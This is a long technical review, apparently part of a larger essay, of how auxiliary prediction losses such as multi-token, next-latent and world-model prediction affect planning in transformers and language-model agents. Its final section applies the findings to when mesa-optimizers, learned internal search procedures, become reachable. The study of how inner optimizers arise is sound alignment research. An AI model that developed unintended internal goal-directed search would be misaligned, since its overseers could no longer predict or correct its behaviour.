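A path-star graph has a centre from which several arms of equal length lead outwards. The model reads a shuffled list of the connections, then the centre and the end of one arm, and has to write out the path between them. With three arms, the graph might be:

```
7 → 12 → 40 → 3
7 → 25 →  8 → 61
7 → 33 → 19 → 54
```

If the goal is 61, the answer is 7, 25, 8, 61. The numbers change from graph to graph, so the model has to learn a method. It could follow every arm outwards to see which one ends at 61. Working backwards is easier, because only 8 leads to 61 and only 25 leads to 8. Either way, the model has to find the right arm before it writes its first step.

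Language models usually learn by next-token prediction. A token is a small unit of text, such as one of these numbers. At each point in training, the model receives the correct answer so far and predicts the next token:

| Answer so far | Next token | What the model needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 25 | Find the arm that ends at 61 |
| 7, 25 | 8 | Copy from the connection 25 → 8 |
| 7, 25, 8 | 61 | Copy from the connection 8 → 61 |

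Only the first row requires looking ahead. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the copying the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. Copying is easy to learn, and once the model has learned it, the later steps no longer train it to look ahead.

The first step alone is a weak training signal. Working backwards to find it takes several lookups in a row, and one wrong lookup leads to an arbitrary node, so a model that gets all but one right does no better than a model that gets none right. If each of l lookups could be any of C operations, there are Cˡ combinations to try, or 10,000 for ten operations and four lookups. Bachmann and Nagarajan show that learning from the first step alone takes exponential time under assumptions like these. They acknowledge that the argument may not apply to the path-star task, because it repeats the same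 lookup each time.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several networks on 200,000 graphs of the same shape. Two were transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. Their layers use attention to let each position in a text collect information from earlier positions. Another was Mamba, a recurrent network. On new graphs, all of the networks found the right path about as often as if they had picked an arm at random. When given a random first step, they nearly always followed that arm to its end, except on graphs with many arms, where training was difficult.

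*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) tracks the order in which a network learned the steps. The network first learned to output the start, then the goal, which was always in the same position in the answer, and then the steps it could copy. Its accuracy on the hard step rose on the training graphs through overfitting but stayed at chance on new graphs.

### Is next-token prediction to blame?

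Bachmann and Nagarajan ran two tests to check their explanation. In the first, they replaced the answer so far with dummy tokens, so the networks had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. On most graphs, the networks could not fit even the training data. On some easier graphs, they learned to solve new examples, including the hard step. Accuracy rose first on the steps nearest the goal, which suggests the networks were learning to work backwards.

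In the second test, the networks wrote the path from the goal to the centre. Every step then had only one possible answer, and even networks trained from scratch learned the task. So the networks could do the necessary lookups, but ordinary training didn't lead them to do so before answering.

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, also attributes the failure to excess supervision, and shows that standard language models can solve the task with suitable changes. Frydenlund argues that the task is hard because it is so minimal that a model can't break it into smaller tasks. Similarly, Nagarajan writes in an online *FAQ* about the original paper that the striking failure requires arms that don't branch, and he expects ordinary training to succeed if graphs of different complexity are mixed. Short arms need only one or two lookups, so a model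 could learn those first, much as Sokoban's easy levels may prepare an agent for harder ones.

### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction keeps the correct answer in the input but adds targets further ahead. In the version that Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, studied, a shared network has k output heads, and head m predicts the token m places ahead:

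L = −(1/T) Σ_t (1/k) Σ_{m=1}^{k} log p_m(x_{t+m} | x₁, …, x_t)

Here T is the length of the text. After training, the model generates its answer using only the first head, so the other heads act as an auxiliary loss. In the example above, the second head has to predict 8 when the answer so far is only 7. It can't copy 8 from the connection 25 → 8, because it hasn't been given 25.

Huang and colleagues found that on graphs with two arms, accuracy with next-token training stayed at 50% however much data they used. Adding one more prediction head raised it to 100% with 500,000 examples. On graphs with five arms, an ordinary eight-layer transformer trained on the next token reached 97% on its training graphs but only 20% on new ones, the same as guessing. With three heads, it reached 100% on both.

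Huang and colleagues also used binary trees to test whether blocking the cheat explains the whole benefit. In these trees, the path splits at every step, so the previous node never determines the next one. Next-token training improved with more data and larger models on this task, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, especially with little data or a small network. The barrier is probably lower in a tree because some choices are easier than others. Just before the goal, the model only has to identify which branch is the goal, and one step earlier it needs a single backward lookup.

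They also tested two harder puzzles. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. In 3-SAT, it has to make seven variables true or false so that 45 logical conditions all hold. The table gives the percentage solved:

| Tokens predicted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 60.3 | 60.4 | 63.2 | 62.1 | 62.8 | 63.2 | 64.9 |
| 3-SAT | 10.4 | 28.2 | 69.5 | 63.1 | 82.8 | 82.0 | 87.5 |

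The gain from multi-token prediction is very large on 3-SAT and small on Countdown. Neither puzzle has a single chain to trace backwards, so the method must also help in other ways. Huang and colleagues examined the networks' internals only on star graphs, so it isn't clear what the networks learned to do on these puzzles.

### How the second head trains the first layer

Their theory covers the smallest case, with two arms and three nodes on each path, in a transformer with two layers. Suppose the connections are 3 → 7, 6 → 0, 7 → 2 and 3 → 6, the goal is 0 and the start is 3. The network reads

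3 7 6 0 7 2 3 6 0 3

and the hard step is 6. The trained network finds it in two stages:

1. In layer 1, each position collects the token just before it. The last position, which holds the start, collects the goal, 0. The position of the 0 in the connection 6 → 0 collects the 6.
2. In layer 2, the last position finds the other 0 in the input and takes the 6 that layer 1 stored there.

This is a small example of a coordination barrier, because neither layer can find the answer without the other. Under next-token training, layer 1 can learn only from an error that passes through layer 2. At first, layer 2 averages over all positions, so the quickest way to reduce the error is for layer 1 to attend to positions where the answer, 6, might be. The token just before the last position is always the goal and never the answer, so the gradient pushes layer 1 away from it, even though layer 1 needs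 that token.

The second head's target is the goal, which is always just before the last position. In the theory, this head reads layer 1 directly, so its error trains layer 1 without passing through the untrained layer 2. Huang and colleagues call this gradient decoupling. They prove that layer 1 then learns to attend to the previous token, and that layer 2 can learn the simple matching problem that remains from next-token prediction.

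In the earlier toy model, an auxiliary loss that trained only the transition model failed when the comparison loop started untrained. Here the prompt supplies the graph, and the auxiliary loss trains part of the procedure that uses it. A prediction loss can therefore help build a lookahead procedure as well as a world model, if its gradient reaches the weights that carry out the procedure. But tracing a path backwards is simpler than a full search, because each node has only one predecessor and the network never has to compare alternatives.

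The proof simplifies training considerably:

- Layer 1 attends by position only, not by what a token is.
- The second head reads layer 1 directly, whereas the heads in the ordinary design sit on top of the whole network.
- Layer 1 finishes learning from the second head alone and then stays fixed while layer 2 learns. In practice, all the losses train both layers at once.
- The result about next-token training covers only the gradient at the very start, when the trained weights are zero. It doesn't rule out a later recovery.

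The circuit in the proof also solves only the hard step. When it should output the goal next, it repeats the 6, and almost no gradient remains to correct the mistake. Bachmann and Nagarajan expected ordinary training to learn paths this short easily, because the missing node is just the one before the goal. The proof is best read as an explanation of how one loss can make another easier to minimize, and it provides little evidence about which full-sized networks will get stuck.

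Attention patterns in the eight-layer transformer give some support for the explanation. At the hard step, the version trained to predict three tokens attended mostly to the goal, in layers 3 and 4, while the next-token version attended mostly to the start. These patterns are weaker evidence than an intervention that redirects the network would be.

### Predicting the next internal state

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, brought latent self-prediction from reinforcement learning to transformers. Let h_t be the network's final internal state after t tokens. A small extra network p receives this state and the next token, and predicts the next state:

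ĥ_{t+1} = p(h_t, x_{t+1})

The training loss, called NextLat, is

L = L_token + λ_h · error(ĥ_{t+1}, sg[h_{t+1}]) + λ_KL · L_KL

where sg marks a stop-gradient, and L_KL trains the predicted state to give the same token predictions as the real one. The model doesn't need p to write its answers.

The small network can't look anything up in the list of connections, so to predict the state that follows 25, it needs the state at the centre to already contain what comes after 25. Teoh and colleagues prove that if the token and state predictions are both perfect, h_t contains everything in the past that is relevant to the future, but they don't prove that training produces perfect predictions.

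One experiment compared NextLat with multi-token prediction and two related methods. Joint multi-token prediction also predicts later tokens, but it receives the correct tokens in between. The Belief State Transformer adds a second transformer that reads the text backwards. Each method was trained on 200,000 examples of each of three graphs, which had two arms with ten nodes per path, five arms with five nodes, and seven arms with seven nodes. NextLat was the only method to solve close to 100% of new examples of all three. The Belief State Transformer solved the first two but began to fail on the third.

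Data probably explains part of the difference. Huang and colleagues' five-arm network was trained on a million examples when it reached 100% with multi-token prediction. Teoh and colleagues also point out that earlier studies of the two related methods made the task easier by using fewer node labels and generating new graphs throughout training.

Countdown shows the same pattern. Next-token training solved 33.1% of problems and the Belief State Transformer 42.3%. The other methods depended on how far beyond the next token their training targets reached:

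| Method | 1 step further | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-token prediction | 39.2% | 49.7% | 57.3% |
| Joint multi-token prediction | 39.0% | 49.4% | 55.0% |
| NextLat | 54.8% | 57.6% | 58.7% |

NextLat's advantage is large with short targets but nearly disappears at eight steps. Most of the advantage comes from state prediction. At one step, NextLat scored 50.7% without the L_KL term and 38.2% without the state-prediction term. Most of the calculation errors were in the last equation, where models that hadn't planned ahead wrote a false result to match the target.

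The benefits are smaller where lookahead matters less. In networks trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, NextLat raised the share of valid new routes from 97.0% to 98.7%. With random detours, both NextLat and multi-token prediction raised the share from 85% to 95%. In a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, NextLat raised the average score on standard tests only from 58.8% to 59.2%.

### Inferring routes that training never showed

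In all these tasks, the prompt contains the graph. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, instead trained a model on example paths through one fixed graph, so it had to store the graph in its weights. Models trained to predict the next token struggle to combine such paths. For example, they often fail to infer that A leads to C if the training data has paths from A to B and from B to C but none from A to C.

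Suppose a training path to node 9 runs 2 → 5 → 7 → 9, and in other paths 6 leads to 7, but no training path to 9 includes 6. At node 2, a second-token loss trains the model to predict 7 two steps ahead. In Zhong and colleagues' simplified model, a transfer layer converts predictions for the next node into predictions for the one after, and it gradually learns which nodes are connected. The model can then make 7 more likely by giving more probability to any node that leads to 7, including 6. This correctly strengthens the link between 6 and the goal 9.

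The same update also strengthens a connection from 2 to 6 that doesn't exist. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the transfer layer to the true map, the false connections stayed weak, with an average weight of 0.16 compared with 1.90 for real connections. The inferred routes reached 0.34, compared with 0.63 for observed routes.

The gains in accuracy were modest. A standard two-token design raised accuracy from 63.8% to 66.4% on paths that required combining several pieces of training data, and from 30.8% to 36.1% on the hardest paths. The best two-token version reached 72.6% and 43.8%, respectively. Its transfer layer was larger and also received the true next node, much as a transition model receives an action. On Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle, the standard design did slightly worse than next-token training at every data size. It also did worse on graphs with 300 nodes until the researchers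 enlarged the network's internal representation, so extra targets can compete for limited capacity.

### What carries over to reinforcement learning

These models learn from correct paths, which a reinforcement learning agent doesn't have. Reward alone wouldn't necessarily remove the barrier, though. Suppose an agent already follows arms perfectly, earns 1 for reaching the goal, and has to choose its first step without any intermediate work. Its expected reward is then the probability π(v₁) that it picks the correct first node v₁, and the policy gradient is

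∇E[π(v₁)] = E[π(v₁) ∇log π(v₁)]

While the agent is guessing among d arms, π(v₁) is 1/d. The gradient therefore points in the same direction as the next-token training gradient on the first step, but is d times smaller. The agent would face the same all-or-nothing problem with a weaker signal.

The agent could solve the task if it could write out intermediate steps, because it could then trace the path backwards before answering. Nagarajan agrees that reinforcement learning or written reasoning could make the task solvable, but he asks whether reinforcement learning can teach a model skills it doesn't already have, and what happens when rewards are very sparse.

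An auxiliary loss would also have different targets from the supervised task, where the later tokens come from a correct path and so carry information about how to reach the goal. While an agent is still guessing, its future observations depend on the arm it happened to pick, so predicting them wouldn't teach it to work backwards from the goal. If the prediction were also conditioned on the chosen first step, the agent could learn where each arm leads. That would be a useful transition model, but the agent would still have to learn from reward to check every arm and pick the one that ends at the goal.

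The experiments therefore show that an extra prediction target can remove a known barrier, but not how often agents trained on reward meet one.

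## Language-model agents trained to predict their environment

A language-model agent acts in an environment, whereas the path-finding networks learned from correct answers and never saw the results of an action. The agent reads a description of its situation, usually writes some reasoning, and then writes an action such as "open cabinet 2". Many test environments also return the result as text, so the same model can learn to predict it without any new parts.

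### Prediction with the policy's own weights

Suppose the agent takes action a in situation s and the environment returns the text s′. The prediction loss is

L_pred(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(s′ | s, a)

This is ordinary next-token prediction applied to the environment's reply. All the weights θ that the loss trains also produce the policy when the model is prompted for an action, whereas UNREAL's prediction heads had their own weights, which the policy never used.

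An agent that writes out its reasoning already has something like Thinker's interface. It can write down a candidate action and a predicted result, then read both before it decides. It still has to learn to do this when it helps, and to adjust its choice based on the prediction.

Designers add prediction in three ways:

- **A warm-up.** The model trains on the prediction loss first and learns to act afterwards.
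- **A reward for accurate prediction.** The model writes a prediction, and reinforcement learning rewards it for coming close to what happened. This can precede training on the task or run alongside it.
- **A loss during reinforcement learning.** The prediction loss joins the policy's loss at every update, as in UNREAL.

Most of the controlled evidence concerns the first two.

### A warm-up on actions the expert didn't take

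*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) started from recordings of expert play. In each recorded situation, the untrained model proposed several other actions, and the researchers ran them. The model then learned to predict the results of the expert's actions and its own, and after that to imitate the expert. A control model only learned to imitate the expert, for the same total number of training steps.

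The warm-up raised the scores of all three models, which had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, on all eight benchmarks. The table gives the range of success rates across the models on four of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | Imitation only | Prediction, then imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household chores in a text game | 78–81% | 83–86% |
| WebShop | Finding and buying a product | 42–52% | 56–60% |
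| TravelPlanner | Planning a trip within constraints | 17–19% | 22–28% |
| WebArena-Lite | Using realistic websites | 4–6% | 7–9% |

On three benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues then trained the models with reinforcement learning on task reward. The models that had learned to predict finished ahead of those that had only imitated on all three. Their lead grew during this training on ALFWorld and narrowed on the other two.

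They tried a second kind of target, which comes closer to training a comparison loop than any loss described so far. The model saw the real results of the expert's action and an alternative, then explained why the expert's was better. They then trained it on these explanations together with the expert's actions. On TravelPlanner, this scored 13 to 15 points higher than imitation alone, compared with a gain of 6 to 9 points from training on prediction. The method needs an expert to identify the better action, so it doesn't show that an agent would learn to make such comparisons from reward.

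None of these comparisons included a model trained to predict wrong results during warm-up, so the gains could come from knowledge of the environment or from some other effect of the extra training stage.

### Rewarding accurate predictions

Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, used a reward instead. The model reasons about an action and then describes the expected result. A separate model turns the prediction and the real result into lists of numbers, and the prediction earns 1 if the two lists are similar enough and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each prompt and gives answer i the advantage

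A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

It makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. The training data came from the model's own play and excluded most of the easily predicted results.

The second benchmark in the table, τ²-Bench, tests customer-service agents that use software tools.

| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Next-token prediction of results | 2.8% | 27.9% |
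| Reward for accurate prediction | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| Task reward only | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| Next-token prediction, then task reward | 80.4% | 40.3% |
| Reward for prediction, then task reward | 87.9% | 43.7% |

Training improved the model's predictions on ALFWorld. Human judges who didn't know which model had written each prediction accepted 11% before training and 67% after. The two prediction methods used the same data, but only the one that used reinforcement learning clearly helped on ALFWorld, so the training method mattered as well as what the model learned.

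Yu and colleagues checked whether extra training alone could explain the gain. They trained a model on the same data with a reward that depended only on whether its answers were properly formatted. It reached 15.1% on ALFWorld, barely better than no training. This control is weaker than it looks. Under GRPO, once all the answers to a prompt are well formed, they earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the reward stops changing the model. The control model may therefore have changed far less than the one it was meant to match.

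### Plans and predictions in Sokoban

In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested a warm-up called SPA on small Sokoban puzzles and other games. As the model plays, it describes the board, writes a plan, predicts the next board and gives its moves. The researchers replace its descriptions and predictions with the true boards, train it on the corrected text, and then train it with reinforcement learning on task reward.

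The experiment compared three versions of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Pass@1 is the success rate for a single attempt, and pass@8 is the share of puzzles solved at least once in eight attempts.

| What the agent writes before its moves | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| A plan only | 25.6% | 34.0% |
| A prediction only | 28.9% | 37.3% |
| Both | 36.3% | 40.6% |

Adding predictions to plans raised the score from 25.6 to 36.3, so the predictions contributed something that the plans didn't. Whether each part makes the other more valuable is less certain, because Chen and colleagues didn't train a version with neither. Predictions alone scored 28.9. If a version with neither scored N, two independent benefits would give a combined score of 25.6 + 28.9 − N, which is below 36.3 only if N is above 18.2. The plan-only version also skipped the warm-up, and each figure comes from one run.

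Each part also worked fairly well alone, which is evidence against a steep coordination barrier. An agent that writes one plan and one prediction doesn't compare possible futures, although it could notice that the plan fails and change its moves.

In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, which also gave the agent the coordinates of the player, box and target, the warm-up improved success only after reinforcement learning. Before any reinforcement learning, it cut success from 15.7% to 8.3%. Afterwards, the agent with the warm-up solved 59.8% of puzzles and the one without it 52.7%. This result fits the auxiliary-loss hypothesis, under which a transition model should be of little use until the agent learns from reward to rely on it.

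The warm-up's benefit depended on showing the model the true boards. When the warm-up used the model's own beliefs about the board instead, the final score was 39.2%, well below the score with no warm-up. Hiding the boards during the warm-up removed its benefit.

Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding accurate descriptions and predictions during reinforcement learning, with no warm-up. On Sokoban, this helped three of their four models and hurt the fourth, and SPA did better than this method on all four. On small Sudoku puzzles, every model trained this way scored almost zero. They suspect that the extra reward interfered with the task reward, though they reimplemented another group's method and may not have found its best settings.

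### True, mismatched and random rewards

Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, ran the control that the earlier studies lacked. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, the model that Yu and colleagues had used on ALFWorld, in three ways:

- with a reward for predicting the true next observation;
- with a reward for matching a real observation from some other moment of play;
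- with a reward decided by a coin toss.

The prompts, the number of updates and the other settings were the same. Each agent then made 64 attempts at every task, with and without a list of the actions currently allowed.

| Training on ALFWorld | One attempt, with list | 64 attempts, with list | One attempt, no list | 64 attempts, no list | Prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 56.2% | 0.02% | 1.1% | 45.8% |
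| True targets | 37.3% | 83.9% | 9.0% | 52.9% | 57.0% |
| Mismatched targets | 34.6% | 83.2% | 14.5% | 70.8% | 27.3% |
| Random reward | 30.4% | 87.2% | 14.3% | 74.1% | 52.8% |

With the list, training on true targets raised single-attempt success by 25.8 points, and training with random rewards raised it by 18.9. Nearly three quarters of the gain therefore required no information about the environment. Training on mismatched targets made the agent much worse at predicting than before training, but its success rate still tripled.

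Without the list, the agent trained on true targets performed worst of the three. Agents then have to compose valid commands themselves, and this agent failed to do so in 65% of its steps, compared with 50% for the agent trained on mismatched targets.

ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments, gave a similar result with much lower scores. True targets raised prediction accuracy from 37% to 72%, and mismatched targets lowered it to 10%. Single-attempt success was 0.7% before training and between 1.1% and 1.7% after each of the three kinds of training. In 64 attempts, the agent with true targets solved 11.5% of the tasks, the one with mismatched targets 14.5%, and the one with random rewards 16.0%. Because almost every attempt fails, the test could hardly detect a benefit from better predictions.

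The pattern also held when Che and colleagues trained the model without GRPO, by having it copy a fixed version of itself that had the target in its prompt. On ALFWorld with the list, the model reached 29.3% with true targets and 26.7% with mismatched ones.

True content did have some effect. Che and colleagues also shuffled the rewards among the answers to each prompt, so that a good prediction could receive a bad one's reward. With true targets, this lowered single-attempt success with the list from 37.3% to 28.4%, close to the result for coin tosses. Breaking the link between accuracy and reward in two different ways thus lowered success by about 7 to 9 points. With eight attempts, true targets no longer did better than mismatched ones.

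### Why a coin toss can help

A random reward shouldn't push a policy in any particular direction. The advantage A doesn't depend on what the model wrote, so the average policy gradient is

E[A ∇log π] = E[A] · E[∇log π] = 0

Something else in the training must explain the steady improvement, but Che and colleagues don't identify it. One candidate is a small bonus for varied output that they included in all the GRPO runs. After training with random rewards, the agent wrote longer reasoning and solved a wider range of tasks, as one might expect from such a bonus. Repeating the experiment without the bonus would test this.

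The untrained agent also made errors that had little to do with its knowledge of the environment. Even with the list available, it produced no valid action on 63% of its steps and spent 25% of its steps in loops. All three kinds of GRPO training cut the share of steps without a valid action to between 14% and 20%, and the share spent in loops to between 2% and 3%. Yu and colleagues had reported a similar drop in invalid and unhelpful actions and attributed it to better knowledge of the environment.

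The trained agents also seemed to deliberate more. Che and colleagues used another language model to count the steps in which an agent weighed alternative actions. With the list, these made up 7.7% of steps before training, 12.3% after training with true targets, 9.7% with mismatched targets and 12.7% with random rewards. Each figure comes from 300 steps, so the small increase with mismatched targets could be chance. The increase with random rewards suggests that an agent can come to compare actions more often without learning anything new about their consequences.

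The agents' choices also depended surprisingly little on their predictions. At 710 fixed decision points, the agent trained on true targets favoured the true next observation much more strongly than the agent trained on mismatched targets did. But the two agents chose similar actions after writing out their reasoning. In one example, the agent with mismatched targets wrote that the microwave wouldn't heat an apple, used the microwave anyway, and completed the task. In the toy model's terms, the quality of the world model, a, differed greatly between the two agents, but their reliance on it, b, seems to have been low.

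### How far the audit reaches

The audit seriously weakens the usual interpretation of Yu and colleagues' first result, the rise from 13.0% to 32.6%. Che and colleagues used almost the same method and model, and they got most of the improvement with random rewards.

It is less informative about the auxiliary-loss hypothesis, because Che and colleagues stopped after the prediction stage and did not go on to train their agents on task reward, which is when an agent would learn to use its model. The 6.9 points that Yu and colleagues gained on ALFWorld after training on task reward might come from better predictions, or from starting with fewer bad habits. Testing this would require giving the agents with true, mismatched and random rewards the same further training on the task.

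SPA comes closest to that experiment because its controls included later reinforcement learning, and in those controls the wrong content did harm. A difference between the two studies may explain the disagreement. A SPA agent describes the board and predicts how it will change just before moving, so errors in that text can lead directly to a bad move. Che and colleagues trained prediction under a separate prompt, and their acting prompt contained no instruction to predict.

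The audit's main experiments also cover one model with 7 billion parameters in two text environments, apparently with one training run per condition. A further test used a related model of the same size on websites shown as screenshots. Random rewards raised the share of tasks solved in 64 attempts from 34.8% to 39.8%, but the test did not include an agent with true targets for comparison.

### What pretraining had already supplied

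True targets may have added little on ALFWorld because the model had already learned a lot about kitchens from text. Before any training on the environment, it predicted the effects of actions correctly 46% of the time by Che and colleagues' measure. The human judges in Yu and colleagues' study accepted only 11% of the same model's predictions, but they required every detail that mattered for the task. Those details often include the contents of closed cupboards, which can't be inferred from general knowledge.

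In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how useful this prior knowledge is. At each step on ALFWorld, their agent proposed four actions. A language model predicted the result of each, and a value network trained on the agent's own play scored the predictions. The agent then took the action whose predicted result scored highest.

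| How the agent chose among its four proposals | Success |
|---|---|
| The most common proposal | 56.9% |
| Predictions by an untrained language model | 61.7% |
| Predictions by a model trained on the environment | 66.4% |
| The real results, from a copy of the environment | 70.4% |

Before training on the environment, the model provided about half the improvement that it did afterward. Pretraining had therefore supplied a usable transition model, and the further training improved it in a way that affected decisions. The trained model predicted results almost perfectly when they followed from what the agent had already seen, but was exactly right only 26% of the time when an action revealed new objects.

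Language models are much less familiar with Sokoban boards. Chen and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between at each token. It was 12 or less for ALFWorld and WebShop but 164 for raw Sokoban boards, far worse than guessing among the seven possible contents of a square. True content may matter more in Sokoban because pretraining had taught the model so little about it. SPA also raised a smaller model's success rate on ALFWorld from 30.4% to 52.1%, but there was no mismatched control, so the audit's objection could apply to this gain too.

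In ScienceWorld, training on true targets nearly doubled prediction accuracy but hardly changed task success. Familiarity can't explain this result. The agent failed to produce a valid action in most steps, so it had little opportunity to use what it had learned.

### Targets chosen for decisions

Another possible explanation is that next observations are the wrong thing to predict. Most of the text that appears when an agent opens a cupboard is irrelevant to its task, and the latent models tested earlier also became more accurate without planning any better. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (Cai, Yang et al., 2026) built training targets around the agent's decisions. Before acting, the agent lists three things it believes about the environment and three open questions. A search finds relevant examples in past play, and a larger language model uses them to correct the beliefs and answer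 the questions. The agent trains on the resulting text, then briefly on expert play, and finally on task reward.

The table gives results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged over three runs.

| Warm-up | ALFWorld, before task reward | ALFWorld, after | WebShop, before | WebShop, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | 74.0% | 4.2% | 59.4% |
| Next observation | 3.1% | 76.8% | 2.1% | 67.2% |
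| Decision-focused text | 24.7% | 83.1% | 10.7% | 73.4% |

As in SPA, learning to predict the next observation made the agent worse at first and somewhat better after training on task reward, although the final difference on ALFWorld was within the variation between runs. Learning to predict decision-focused targets helped at both stages. With a 7-billion-parameter model, agents trained on these targets still scored about 3 points higher on each benchmark after training on task reward than agents trained to predict the next observation.

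Cai and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. The advantage remained when both methods trained on the same amount of text, and when the 7-billion-parameter agent's own model generated the targets. But they didn't test mismatched targets, such as accurate answers to questions from an unrelated situation, so the audit's objection still applies. Their targets also describe what matters for the next action, so they are partly advice about how to act, and an agent could benefit from that advice without using it to predict anything.

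Gao and colleagues have a stronger answer, because they made the agent's training depend on the predicted consequences of its actions. Their full method, WM-PPO, trains the policy to favour the proposed action whose predicted state has the highest value. It also tests some of these preferences by playing out both of the actions compared, and gives more weight to the kinds of comparison that have proved reliable. With a similar amount of real interaction, WM-PPO solved 87.5% of ALFWorld tasks and 52.9% of ScienceWorld tasks, compared with 63.5% and 39.3% for the same reinforcement learning algorithm alone.

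In a smaller experiment, Gao and colleagues separated the effect of the predictions from that of extra training. They updated one policy using the choices based on predictions and another using the most common proposals, with the same data and number of updates. The first policy rose from 57.1% to 65.3%, while the second stayed at 56.9%, so the improvement here came from the information in the comparisons rather than from updating alone.

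However, the designers built the comparison into WM-PPO's training, and the finished policy acts without the world model or the value network. The trained agent more often completes necessary steps first, such as cleaning a plate before putting it away. As with MuZero's policy network, this could be a learned habit rather than a comparison the agent makes itself.

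## What this means for when mesa-optimizers become reachable

A mesa-optimizer becomes reachable once small changes to a network's weights can lead to one without a large loss of performance along the way. Researchers could locate that point by the amount of training, the size of the network or the difficulty of the task. An auxiliary loss makes mesa-optimizers reachable earlier if an agent trained with it starts to search after less training or in a smaller network than an agent trained on reward alone, or on a task where the reward-only agent never would.

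The argument that prediction losses make mesa-optimizers reachable has three steps. First, the loss produces a transition model that a planner could use. Second, a crude planner using this model increases the agent's reward. Third, training continues to improve the planner instead of developing a reactive policy good enough to make planning unnecessary.

### Does the first planner earn more reward?

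Auxiliary losses can produce a usable transition model if the training environment is varied and the loss covers the details that affect decisions. A falling prediction error is weak evidence that they have done so. In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, the auxiliary head predicted the same physical quantities as the decoder used to measure the result, so the encoder was almost certain to score better. The paper treats that improvement only as a check that the loss worked, and separately tests whether the improvement helped a planner.

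It is less certain that a crude planner would earn more reward with such a model. *Second Thoughts* (2026) uses a fixed search and doesn't assume that planning with it will increase reward. Its agent doesn't plan for the first 20,000 steps, while its world model improves. After that, planning starts only when the agent's average return has risen by less than 5% over the last 50,000 steps. Before accepting a plan, the agent also compares it with its reactive policy's proposal, using fresh predictions for both. A search that forms inside a network has none of these safeguards, so the agent earns less reward if it acts on the search while the model is still poor.

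One advantage of a new search is that it can run again at every step. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) found that planners often had a successful plan among their candidates but didn't choose it, because the world model scored another one higher. Replanning and wider searches made up for much of this. On PointMaze, a maze task, replanning with a small search succeeded 89.6% of the time, compared with 77.1% for planning once with nearly five times as many candidates in total. On Push-T, the single large search did better, succeeding 67.4% of the time compared with 36.1%. A small learned search could replan often but couldn't score thousands of plans, so it would probably become useful sooner on tasks like PointMaze.

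A weak search may also do less damage. *CriticJEPA* points out that a gradient-based search responds to how the model's error changes with the actions, so even small errors can mislead it if they vary sharply. A planner that compares only two or three options is less likely to find one that the model overrates.

### The reactive policy improves too

Even a useful planner has to outperform a reactive policy, and prediction losses give that policy better features too, as MR.Q showed. In the Procgen experiments, image reconstruction helped an agent without search about as much as it helped MuZero. In the toy model of the barrier, a prediction loss improves the world model but may also raise the quality the world model needs before planning is worthwhile. If the reactive policy gains more than the planner does, the loss could delay planning.

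Hubinger and colleagues argue that varied tasks tip this competition towards the planner. They measure optimization power in bits, where each bit halves the range of policies still under consideration. Suppose that training supplies P bits and that the environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. The network can itself apply x bits in each situation by searching, but training has to spend f(x) bits to produce a network that can do so. The total for each situation is then

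(P − f(x)) / N + x

Training has to divide its effort among all N situations, while the network can apply its whole search to the current one. Searching is therefore worthwhile when x > f(x)/N, or equivalently when N > f(x)/x. With invented numbers, if a 5-bit search takes 600 bits of training effort to produce, it is worthwhile in an environment with more than 120 kinds of situation.

The model doesn't include auxiliary losses, but they are easy to add. A loss that supplies part of the planner lowers f(x). If it halves f(x) to 300 bits, search becomes worthwhile with only 60 kinds of situation. A loss that makes all training more effective raises P instead. P doesn't appear in the condition for N, so such a loss can't make search worthwhile on a less varied task. It can still make search appear after fewer training steps, because training reaches f(x) bits sooner.

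Hubinger and colleagues warn that the model makes many questionable assumptions. It also assumes that training finds the best value of x, so it can show at most when a planner is worth having, not whether training can reach one.

Their other argument concerns compression. For an agent that has to get through one long maze, a list of all the turns takes much more information to specify than an algorithm that finds a path through any maze. If training favours short descriptions, it might produce the general algorithm even though the agent only ever sees one maze. A prediction loss should strengthen this effect, because the network has to store a transition model anyway, and a planner that reuses it only has to add a search procedure. This last point is an inference, and it fails if the policy can't use the weights that store the model.

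Some prediction losses might even train the search itself. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network may be unable to predict human behaviour without something similar to human judgment, and that a system able to reason about optimization could reuse that machinery for its own decisions. Predicting human writing might have this effect, though predicting video frames or a robot arm's position wouldn't. For the same reasons, they suggest that designers could make mesa-optimizers less likely by training many separate systems on narrow tasks.

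### Does gradient descent favour search?

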